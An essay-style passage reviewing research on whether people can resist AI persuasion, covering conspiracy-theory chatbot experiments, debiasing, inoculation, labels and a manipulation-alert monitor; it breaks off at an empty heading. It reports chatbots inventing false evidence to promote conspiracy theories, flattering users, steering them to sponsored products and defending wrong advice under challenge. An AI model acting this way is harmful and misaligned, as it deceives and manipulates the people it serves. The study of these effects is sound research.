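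The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that people believe first and doubt later. Their participants read statements about invented words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", this tendency disappeared. People therefore seem to be more vigilant when a falsehood would affect what else they believe, and easier for a persuader to mislead on subjects that don't interest them.

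### Mercier's case against gullibility

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the 2010 article, thinks people are generally too hard to influence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he argued that if listeners usually lost by listening, they would have evolved to stop. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust one another, generally ignore a person who points to where something is. But communication can work even between enemies if the signal is hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. A sick or injured gazelle can't do this, so the jump is a reliable sign to the dogs that a chase would probably fail. Mercier infers that humans can rely so heavily on what others tell them only because they are good at judging which messages to believe.

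Mercier also has more direct evidence. In laboratory studies, people with a strong but wrong intuition about a logic puzzle readily change their answer when given a good argument. Attempts to persuade the public have been much less successful. Mercier puts fake news at 2% or 3% of the information on social networks, and says its readers are overwhelmingly people with extreme politics who already agree with it. People who distrust vaccines or believe an election was stolen have usually heard the accurate account and rejected it. Mercier therefore thinks rejecting good information is a bigger problem than accepting bad information.

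The evolutionary argument is weaker than the direct evidence. It implies that listening to others was beneficial on average in the past, but a new kind of speaker could still do listeners great harm. Mercier accepts that modern conditions differ from those in which human judgment evolved, but he told 80,000 Hours that he was not worried about persuasive AI. He argued that attention is scarce, so nobody would read another thousand articles on a subject, and that readers rely on newspapers and colleagues who would lose their reputation if a story turned out to be false.

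Mercier conceded that the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive if he could answer every reader's objections in person. He doubted that anyone could do this on a large scale, because people don't have the time. But chatbots can already answer millions of people individually, and many users choose to spend time with them. Mercier's evidence about leaflets, articles and broadcasts may not apply to these conversations.

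### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested how people respond to the number of arguments in a message. Students read a proposal for new graduation requirements, supported by either three or nine arguments. Debatrix's *Tip bij cursus argumenteren*, a Dutch guide to arguing, explains that some students learned the change would come within a year and others that it was ten years away, when it would no longer affect them. Students with little at stake agreed more when there were nine arguments, while for those with more at stake the effect depended on how good the arguments were.

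*Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) suggests how people might acquire this habit. If strong messages usually contain longer and more detailed arguments than weak ones, people may learn that "length implies strength". Length is also easier to judge than the quality of each argument, which takes careful attention.

The effect does not always appear, however. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a later experiment, also compared nine arguments with three, and made some students more involved by letting them vote on their final exam questions. Neither the number of arguments nor the students' involvement had a significant overall effect. The arguments were of moderate quality, which may have affected the result. Counting arguments is therefore a plausible but unproven partial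 explanation of why AI systems that make more factual claims are more persuasive.

### How a cue loses its value

Suppose people use the number of specific facts in a case as a cue to whether it is sound. Suppose also that, among human speakers, 60% of sound cases and 15% of unsound ones include many such facts (the percentages are invented for illustration). The rates differ because people with an unsound case have to search harder for supporting facts or make them up.

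A woman listens to an argument for a new bypass. She starts with no view either way, so she gives it a 50% chance of being sound. The speaker then presents many specific facts. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the case is sound becomes:

(0.60 × 0.50) ÷ (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50) = 0.30 ÷ 0.375 = 80%

She is right to be impressed. But suppose the argument comes from an AI system that can produce many facts for any position, so that they accompany 100% of sound cases and 100% of unsound ones. The same formula now gives:

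(1 × 0.50) ÷ (1 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.50) = 50%

The facts are not evidence of whether the case is sound, so her belief should not change. If she keeps using the rule she learned from human speakers, it still moves to 80%.

This matters more as she hears more arguments. Out of 100 sound and 100 unsound cases from human speakers, 60 sound ones and 15 unsound ones would have enough facts to impress her. If all 200 came from the AI system, they would all convince her, including the 100 unsound ones. If half came from AI and she couldn't tell which, 80% of the sound cases and 57.5% of the unsound ones would have many facts. A case with many facts would then have about a 58% chance of being sound, so the cue would still have some value, but much less than she thought.

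The cue used to work because, like the gazelle's jump, it was hard to fake. The example assumes she looks only at the number of facts. If she could recognise false facts, or notice when true ones did not support the conclusion, she would have a better cue and the AI system's advantage would shrink.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In four studies with nearly 4,000 participants, Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue for or against a conspiracy theory, which tested whether people recognise an unsound case. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the chatbot usually had a bad case when it argued for one. If people could tell, it should have been more persuasive when it argued against.

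In the first study, which used the version of GPT-4o without safeguards, it did not. The table compares that result with those for the other versions of GPT-4o and three newer models, in points on a 100-point belief scale. All except the truthful version were allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
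|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o instructed to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Participants in the first study also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories slightly stronger than those against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They may have enjoyed hearing support for an idea they had picked because it seemed partly credible.

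The instruction to be truthful mainly weakened the chatbot's promotion of the theories, partly because the chatbot didn't always try to promote them. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, it made no attempt, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it was still about 64% as effective as the standard version. GPT-5.2, another model in the fourth study, mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote even without the instruction, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

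True statements can also mislead, so a listener who checked every claim could still reach the wrong conclusion. A chatbot can pick suggestive facts, leave out their context and place them side by side so that they seem to prove something. With standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, almost as much as across all conversations.

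The new beliefs were easy to reverse. After the first study, participants learned that the chatbot might have lied, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second study, one participant who began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour was 99% confident after the first conversation and 10% confident after the correction. But these corrections came immediately, from researchers who admitted the deception. A real manipulator would not offer such a correction, and a belief held and defended for a year may be harder to change. Wardle (2026) criticises research on using language models against false beliefs for relying mostly on short-term changes in attitude, a limitation that applies here too.

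### How much of Mercier's case survives

These results support Mercier's claim that people respond to reasons, since participants changed their minds when they heard arguments and again when they heard better information. Another experiment suggests that people don't simply count facts. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with a chat about something else, the chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about each event by about 7 points. A written list of the known facts had much less effect. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so in that case the chatbot relied less on evidence than it usually does with older theories, and more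 on advice not to jump to conclusions.

But Mercier's account also requires people to accept good arguments more readily than bad ones, and on average they did not. They did favor good arguments in some ways. In the first study, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The difference was larger in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When the chatbot argued against their theory, the share who would probably post something in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When it argued for the theory, the share rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and each rise could be due to chance. People may take more care when a mistake could damage their reputation, which would fit Mercier's emphasis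 on reputation and would slow the spread of false beliefs.

The study's design also made it harder for participants to protect themselves. Costello and colleagues accepted only people whose confidence in the theory was between 25% and 75%, so they had no firm belief that the chatbot could contradict. Participants had also agreed to a conversation, so the chatbot already had their attention. All this is compatible with Mercier's explanation of why mass propaganda usually fails. His confidence that AI will make little difference is harder to defend, because a chatbot can give uncertain people the kind of detailed, responsive argument that he considers persuasive.

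Checking the source is also less useful with a chatbot. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) points out that a listener can ask what a human speaker stands to gain, how often they have been right, and where they heard something. A language model draws on more sources than it can name and stakes no reputation on any particular answer. It may supply references, but people can't tell an invented one from a real one without looking it up. They instead judge the personality they imagine behind the text, which depends heavily on how the developer designed the chatbot. The developer has a reputation to protect, but one bad answer in a private conversation is unlikely to damage it.

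### Traits that may get past vigilance

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, extends this argument to chatbots that nobody designed to manipulate people. They write fluently, seem helpful and have no obvious motive to mislead. Maynard calls these traits "honest non-signals" because the chatbot really has them, but they don't indicate what they would in a person. Someone who speaks clearly about a difficult subject has usually studied it, and a stranger who patiently answers twenty questions probably means well. A language model does both easily, whether its answer is right or wrong.

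People have learned to discount some claims that take little effort to make, such as an advertiser's boast that its coffee is the best in town. Maynard thinks this is harder with chatbots because their text looks as though it took effort, responds to the user's own question and has no visible sales motive, so the user may never start to doubt it. Users could make the problem worse by asking the chatbot whether an argument is good instead of judging it themselves. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which could add to the problem by rewarding agreement with the user. Maynard cites research in which people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

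Maynard presents all this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, though parts of it have support. Experiments have found that people judge easily processed statements as more likely to be true, even when they know better or have been warned. But vigilance is partly learned, as the growth of scepticism about advertising shows, so people could learn to discount fluent text too. Maynard expects the effect to be weaker when users know the subject well, compare several sources or often discover the chatbot's mistakes.

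A more speculative suggestion is that sophisticated users are at greater risk, because they use AI more and are confident that they would notice a problem. The conspiracy experiments give some reason to doubt this. Frequent AI users changed their beliefs less, and educated people changed theirs slightly less. People who said they trusted AI changed theirs more. However, those experiments measured the effect of one conversation with a chatbot that was trying to persuade, whereas Maynard is concerned with people who work with a helpful chatbot for months and gradually stop checking what it tells them.

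### When people stop arguing back

People can also test a claim by objecting to it and seeing how well the speaker answers. They may do this less with AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants thought they were talking to a chatbot and others thought they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against their initial opinion. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

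The effect seems to have occurred because people saw no point in arguing with an AI. In pilot studies, they rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. Not arguing with someone who can't change their mind is a sensible rule, but arguing also makes people think of reasons for their own view, and they lose this protection when they stay silent. The topics were everyday matters of opinion, so people might argue harder about their politics or savings. The effect can't explain why AI beat skilled human persuaders in the 2026 contest, because participants there didn't know whether their partner was an AI or a person.

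Objecting to a chatbot's advice may not help much if it can answer every objection. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers analysed 4,339 prompts and looked at how the model responded when the consultants questioned its advice. It first gave more statistics supporting its original recommendation. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised greater effort, but kept the same conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of arguments and appeals. The model defended its recommendations this way even when they were wrong.

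Some of this behaviour may be innocent, since many of the consultants asked for clarification or justification, and a longer defence is a natural response. Walsh also doesn't report how many consultants accepted bad advice as a result. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may respond differently to criticism. Still, the study identifies another cue that is more reliable with people than with chatbots. A human expert who can answer every objection probably knows the subject, but a language model can produce a confident answer whether or not its original advice was sound. The researchers therefore recommend checking facts outside the chat, so that the evidence doesn't come from the same model as the advice.

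## Debiasing and learned resistance

People can learn the habit of checking a chatbot's facts elsewhere, and perhaps they can also learn to notice flattery or an arbitrary starting number. According to the exploitability argument, such learning will not help enough, because biases survive learning and changes of context (premise 2) and people and institutions will not adapt in time (premise 5). Psychologists have tested premise 2 by trying to train people out of particular biases, and part of premise 5 by teaching people how persuaders work and then trying to mislead them.

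### Training people to avoid biases

Early attempts at debiasing, or training and redesign to reduce a cognitive bias, were disappointing. People learned to avoid an error in the problems they had practised but still made it in others. Weather forecasters, for example, judge the chance of rain very well but are overconfident about general knowledge.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had more success with a single training session funded by an American intelligence research agency. Participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. The video explained three biases, gave examples and suggested remedies, such as considering the opposite explanation. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to bring out the same biases. After each level, they learned how biased their decisions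 had been and practised on new problems.

The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), blaming people's character for behaviour their situation explains, and thinking oneself less biased than others. The second covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming other people think as one does. The table shows how far participants' bias scores fell from their level in a test before the training.

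| Training | Immediately afterwards | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

Anchoring and judging by resemblance were substantially weaker three months later, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are as persistent as visual illusions. The first game also reduced forms of confirmation bias that it had not covered.

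However, everyone in these experiments received some training, so we cannot tell how much people would have improved just from taking similar tests three times. Practice cannot explain the whole result, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the game or the video, and the game usually worked better. But practice might explain part of the improvement on the untaught forms of confirmation bias, which was at least as large after two months as the improvement on the taught ones.

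People who watched the video were better at naming the biases and telling them apart immediately afterwards than people who played the game, but the players committed fewer of them overall. Recognising a bias and avoiding it seem to be partly separate skills, and the game gave people practice at avoiding it.

A harder test is whether the training helps when nobody has mentioned bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, offered the first game to students at a French business school. In a separate class, with different teachers, the students had to decide whether a motor racing team should enter a race. The case was based on the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after a cold night. One graph showed engine failures at different temperatures and seemed inconclusive. Only students who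 compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold.

Of the students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. According to the article's abstract, trained students were 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but these figures give a reduction of about 19%. The effect was not detectably weaker among students who had played more than six weeks earlier. Trained students also wrote fewer arguments for racing, but not significantly more against it.

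The students had picked their own training sessions, so those who signed up early may have been more careful people, and they did score slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. But the difference remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this, and when they compared only students who had trained within three days of the case, before or after. This is good evidence that debiasing can transfer to a new problem, but much bias remained, since most of the trained students still chose to race.

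### What traders learn from the market

Experience can also reduce a bias without any training. The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because one owns it. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List tested for it at a sports card show. He gave each participant one of two souvenirs of similar value and offered to exchange it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted, since about half would have received the one they liked less. Only 23% of ordinary visitors did, but the rate was 47% among those who normally made at least six trades a month and 7% among those who traded less. Professional dealers accepted about as often as the frequent traders.

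People who don't become attached to their possessions may be more likely to take up trading, so List ran a further test to separate experience from this kind of selection. He found that experience did reduce the endowment effect. He later found that experienced card traders were also more willing to exchange everyday goods such as mugs and chocolate bars, so what they had learned extended beyond sports cards. But this took a great deal of experience, and some other errors persisted. In 2002 List found that even professional dealers could value a set of good cards more highly than the same set with some inferior cards added. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found in 2003 that arbitrary anchors continued to affect people's valuations in repeated markets.

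One reason may be that some errors produce more feedback than others. A collector who refuses good swaps sees other people making them and ends up with cards he doesn't want. A dealer who sees only the larger set of cards has no way to learn that she would have paid more for the smaller one. Feedback would also explain why people quickly stopped reversing their preferences once a trader was taking their money. If a chatbot persuades someone of a false claim about immigration or vaccines, she may never find out that it is false, so she has much less opportunity to learn than the collector.

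### Changing the format or teaching a skill

Conjunction errors become rarer when people think about numbers of individuals, and the same is true of errors with conditional probabilities. Suppose that 2% of emails are fraudulent, and a filter flags 90% of the fraudulent ones and 5% of the legitimate ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged email is fraudulent is:

(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 27%

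Natural frequencies, which are counts of cases, make it easier to see how likely an email flagged by a fraud filter is to be fraudulent. Of 1,000 emails, 20 are fraudulent, and the filter flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 legitimate ones. So 18 of the 67 flagged emails are fraudulent.

McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined the research on such problems and found that 4% of people answered correctly when the problem gave probabilities and 24% when it gave natural frequencies. Most people still answer incorrectly with natural frequencies, partly because many convert the counts back into probabilities and then get confused.

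Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer instead taught people to convert probabilities into natural frequencies themselves. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), they compared a computer tutorial on this method with one on putting probabilities into Bayes' formula. Both groups applied what they had learned to new problems about equally well, but the frequency group improved more at first and forgot less. Medical students who had learned to use natural frequencies for a simple diagnosis could also solve harder problems, including 40% of those in which a test had three possible results and 81% of those with two tests.

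Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) call this kind of teaching a boost, an intervention that improves people's ability to make their own choices. They suggest distinguishing boosts from nudges by what happens when the intervention ends. Behaviour should return to what it was after a nudge is removed, but the effect of a successful boost should last. People also have to know what a boost is for, because teaching them a skill requires their cooperation. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also describe short-term boosts, which help only in one context. Presenting a particular risk in natural frequencies is a short-term boost, while teaching people to convert any risk into natural frequencies is a long-term one.

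People who have learned to work out frequencies can usually still use that skill when a persuader withholds them. For example, a chatbot promoting a medical test might say only that the test detects 90% of cancers. This doesn't help a patient who needs someone else to supply the frequencies, but one who can work them out will realise that she also needs to know how common the cancer is and how often the test gives a false alarm. She still has to find those numbers, preferably from a source other than the chatbot.

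Many boosts teach people a better heuristic. In their review *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2025) give the example of small business owners who learned a few rules of thumb, such as keeping business and personal money in separate accounts. This worked better than conventional accounting lessons. Another example is lateral reading, which professional fact-checkers use. When they come across an unfamiliar website, they search for what others say about it instead of studying its arguments closely.

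These successes count against premise 2 but don't refute it. The psychologist Lawrence Phillips complained in 1983 that the classic experiments on bias, which gave people one attempt at each problem, amounted to a "psychology of first impressions". With practice, people's second and third impressions are often better. But Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that boosts require motivation and mental effort, may widen the gap between people who have these and people who don't, and can become an excuse for leaving people to protect themselves.

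### How people learn persuaders' tactics

Resisting a persuader takes different knowledge from solving a problem about probability. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described how people learn, from childhood onwards, what advertisers and salespeople do, why they do it and how to respond. People learn this from their own experience, friends and family, and public discussion of advertising. They combine it with what they know about the particular persuader and the subject.

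The important moment is when a person recognises a persuasion tactic, which Friestad and Wright called a "change of meaning". A customer trying on a jacket enjoys a shop assistant's compliment until it occurs to him that the assistant says this to everyone. He then hears the compliment as a sales technique, and it may put him off. He can recognise the tactic and still buy the jacket if he likes it.

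This account gives some reason to doubt premise 5, because it implies that a tactic becomes less effective as knowledge of it spreads. But people don't always use what they know. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that customers who were busy dealing with a salesperson were less suspicious than people who merely watched, unless the salesperson's motive was obvious. Chatbot users are often in the same position as those customers. A user reading a long reply and thinking about her next question is busy, and she may have no reason to suspect that her assistant has a motive.

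*How to Outsmart an AI* (Zeller, 2026), published in the magazine *Skeptic*, already advises such users to apply the familiar tools of sceptical thinking. It compares AI systems that use personal information with fortune tellers who eavesdrop in the market before meeting a client. The advice draws on long experience of human tricksters, not on trials with chatbots.

### Inoculation

Inoculation means exposing people to a weakened form of a misleading technique so that they resist it later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. People usually receive a warning that someone may try to mislead them, along with a harmless example of the technique and an explanation of how it works.

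Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short inoculation videos in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). The videos explained five manipulation techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (presenting two options as if there were no others), scapegoating and personal attacks. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made participants better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones.

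The researchers then showed videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked 22,632 users one test question within about a day. Those who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5 percentage points more often than those who had not. The effect was small, but people were watching YouTube as usual and had not agreed to a lesson. The study also shows that a defence can reach many people through the same channels as a persuader. The question tested only recognition, so the study did not show whether anyone believed or shared fewer false stories afterwards.

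Psychological inoculation against misinformation can wear off. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed 11,759 participants over time in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025). Text and video inoculations could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade faster. Reminders that strengthened people's memory of the lesson slowed the decline. Forgetting therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, which is fixable in principle but requires continued reminders.

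### Learning to doubt or learning to discriminate

People who have learned to spot more false stories may only have become more suspicious of all stories. The table gives three invented sets of answers from someone judging 100 true and 100 false headlines.

| | False headlines she rejects | True headlines she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 |
| After training that makes her suspicious | 75 | 35 |
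| After training that helps her discriminate | 75 | 20 |

Both kinds of training lead her to reject 15 more false headlines, so a researcher who showed her only false headlines could not tell the two kinds of training apart. But the first kind also leads her to reject 15 more true headlines, so the gap between true and false headlines stays at 40. The second doesn't change how many true headlines she rejects, so the gap widens to 55.

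In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023), Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on games such as *Bad News*, in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by producing it. Their method distinguishes between the ability to tell true news from fake and a general tendency to answer "false". They found that the games had increased the tendency without improving the ability.

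General suspicion does more harm where most information is true. If 30 of every 1,000 stories are false, in line with Mercier's estimate for social networks, the suspicious reader in the example rejects 4 or 5 more false stories than before and about 146 more true ones.

The best reply to the objection is a later meta-analysis of 33 inoculation experiments with 37,075 people, which used the same kind of method. It found that inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything (reported in Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026, *AI Watchdog*). The meta-analysis had much more evidence than the original reanalysis, and it makes general distrust an unlikely explanation for the effects of inoculation as a whole, though it doesn't show that every game or video works. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments with 7,286 people in which a lesson on emotional manipulation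 helped people identify the technique but improved their judgment of what was true only when they also received a reminder to think about accuracy. Honest people sometimes use emotional language too, so recognising it is not enough to tell whether a story is true.

### Labels and repeated encounters with AI

Labeling AI-written messages is a simple way to alert people to AI persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested whether labels make such messages less persuasive. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The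 labels didn't significantly change that effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so they had not overlooked the labels. They may have reasoned, sensibly, that who wrote an argument about student athletes doesn't affect how good it is, which would explain why the labels failed. Warnings about a chatbot's purpose also made little difference in the experiments on conspiracy theories and investment funds. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products, and an explicit "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect.

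Labels seem to give people information that they don't know how to use against persuasion. Labels may still be worth having for other reasons, such as helping people complain to the right company.

Experience with AI might teach people to resist its persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a paid quiz while a persuader tried to talk them into either the right or the wrong answer. The persuader was either a person who could earn a bonus or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People followed the AI's advice about 68% of the time and the human's about 60%. But the AI's lead shrank as the quiz went on, perhaps because people grew used to its style.

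If this happened generally, people would adapt to AI persuasion just by using chatbots, which would count against premise 5. But a decline over one quiz is weak evidence of lasting resistance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and a persuader that can change its style could keep people from getting used to it. The decline would count as learning only if people also rejected more of the AI's bad advice while still following its good advice.

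### Warnings during a conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested two ways of protecting people from a manipulative chatbot: a lesson beforehand and an alert at the moment of manipulation. Their program, AI Watchdog, appears beside the chat as an animated dog. A separate language model reads each reply, and when it detects a manipulative pattern, the dog barks, names the pattern and asks the user to reconsider.

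The 150 American participants planned a trip to Paris and then researched a work presentation on social media. In each task, the chatbot used five tactics at fixed points. It flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories or feelings, introduced a topic the user had not raised, and encouraged something harmful. To favour a brand, for example, it called one Paris hotel "a boutique gem" and described another in a single plain sentence, although the second was cheaper and had better reviews. After each tactic, participants made a decision, and the researchers counted how often they went along with the chatbot.

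Each of the five groups had 30 people. The control group had no help. Two groups learned about the tactics in advance, and one of these also practised by writing a manipulative message. The other two groups received alerts during the conversation. One of these groups could dismiss the alerts, while the other had to answer them in writing before continuing.

| Protection | Decisions that followed the chatbot |
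|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Lesson beforehand | 60.0% |
| Lesson and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alert that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert that users had to answer | 63.0% |

Only the alert that users could dismiss had a statistically significant effect compared with no protection. Both lessons reduced compliance by about 12 points but narrowly missed significance, and groups of 30 are too small to rank the alerts and lessons reliably. The researchers had predicted that the alert would work better if users had to write an answer, but it clearly did not work much better.

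The hotel decision gives the most concrete sign of protection. Half of the control group chose the more expensive hotel with worse reviews, compared with 13% of the group with alerts they could dismiss (about 15 people versus 4). Participants could check the prices and ratings themselves. For most of the other decisions, compliance meant accepting a suggestion, such as a restaurant recommended after a compliment, which was not always a mistake. Someone who rejected every suggestion would also have appeared perfectly protected, so these decisions, like a test with only false headlines, cannot distinguish better judgment from general suspicion.

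Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the planned tactics. Alerts did not increase flagging, and people who received them reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. People flagged flattery only 4% of the time and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it, more than for any other tactic. They flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience most often, at 14%, but still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with those claims. This is the reverse of what one would expect from Friestad and Wright's account, since people resisted tactics they did not seem to recognise and sometimes followed suggestions despite recognising the tactic. But the flag may have been a poor measure of recognition, because people busy planning a trip have little reason to click on it.

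The program also made many mistakes. Participants who could dismiss the alerts received about 13 each, including about 4 on replies where the researchers had planned no manipulation. Human judges found manipulation in only 2% of such replies, so most of the 4 were probably false alarms. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which errors by monitoring systems turned people away from accurate information. They also note that people stop paying attention to repeated warnings, although varying how the warnings look slows this. A half-hour session is too short to show whether users would still listen to the dog after a month.

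Such an alert is closer to a nudge than a boost by Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test, because nobody has shown that it leaves people with a skill once the alerts stop. This may not matter if the software is always running, but people's safety would then depend on who ran it and how well it kept up with newer chatbots.

### When the persuader relies on facts

These defences mostly teach people to recognise named tactics, such as flattery, scapegoating and emotional language. But chatbots in political conversations have persuaded best by presenting many factual claims, which an honest and well-informed adviser might also do. Learning to spot false dichotomies gives people no reason to object to a polite list of figures about the health service. Nobody has yet shown that inoculation protects people in such a conversation.

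People could easily be taught to treat a large number of claims as a persuasion tactic, since an AI system can produce facts for any position. This lesson is sensible, but listeners who ignore the facts altogether also lose what an accurate chatbot could teach them, including the evidence that has led many people to abandon conspiracy theories. To do better, they have to check whether the claims are true and whether they support the conclusion.

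She cannot check 37 claims, but she could check a few at random. In the most persuasive conversations of the 2025 British experiments, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. If she checked five claims from such a conversation, the chance of finding at least one false one would be:

1 − 0.70⁵ ≈ 83%

If only 10% of a chatbot's claims were false, the same test would find at least one false claim 41% of the time (1 − 0.90⁵). One false claim is therefore a reason to check more, not proof of bad faith. The method also fails against a persuader who selects true facts and omits the rest. To notice the omissions, she needs to know what the other side would say. Lateral reading helps because it takes her to sources the persuader did not choose.

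Knowing the subject might be a better defence than knowing the tactics. In the 2026 contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they knew about each issue before the conversation. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who said they knew less and 5.4 among those who said they knew more. That fits the idea that AI persuades by telling people things they don't know. However, the difference was modest, and it concerns only AI's lead over humans, not its whole effect. People who know more about an issue may also differ in other ways, such as holding firmer opinions.

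Premise 2 seems too strong given the evidence on training. A single hour of practice can weaken several biases for months, and some of the improvement carries over to new problems. Premise 5 is harder to dismiss. People learn most reliably when they practise and soon find out they were wrong, as traders do, but a persuasive chatbot rarely gives them that feedback. Lessons about old tactics are already available and can reach millions of people, but defending against many plausible claims takes time and outside sources each time.

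## From experiments to real-world influence and stronger AI

Researchers who study AI persuasion usually pay people to read what a chatbot writes, whereas a voter can delete a campaign's text message unopened. The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and most experiments on AI measure only the second. These experiments may therefore overstate AI's current influence. They may also understate what stronger systems could do, because the conversations last only minutes and the chatbot controls nothing except its own replies.

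### Why campaigns rarely change votes

Political scientists knew long before chatbots that real voters are hard to persuade. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising by American campaigns, and added nine studies of their own. The table shows the average gain in support in the 40 earlier experiments, in percentage points.

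| Type of election and timing | Average effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaign contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic estimate they consider defensible is one in 175.

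Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because in Kalla and Broockman's studies canvassers spoke to voters face to face and the average effect was still zero. They argue that by the final weeks voters have already heard the arguments from both sides that they care to remember, and that party loyalty mostly decides whatever those arguments haven't. Primaries and ballot measures lack a party label to guide voters, which would explain why campaigns do better there.

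AI may be more persuasive than the people these campaigns relied on. In the 2026 contest, AI moved opinions nearly twice as far as professional canvassers. If that ratio held for votes in a general election, AI would change about one vote in 400 instead of one in 800.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

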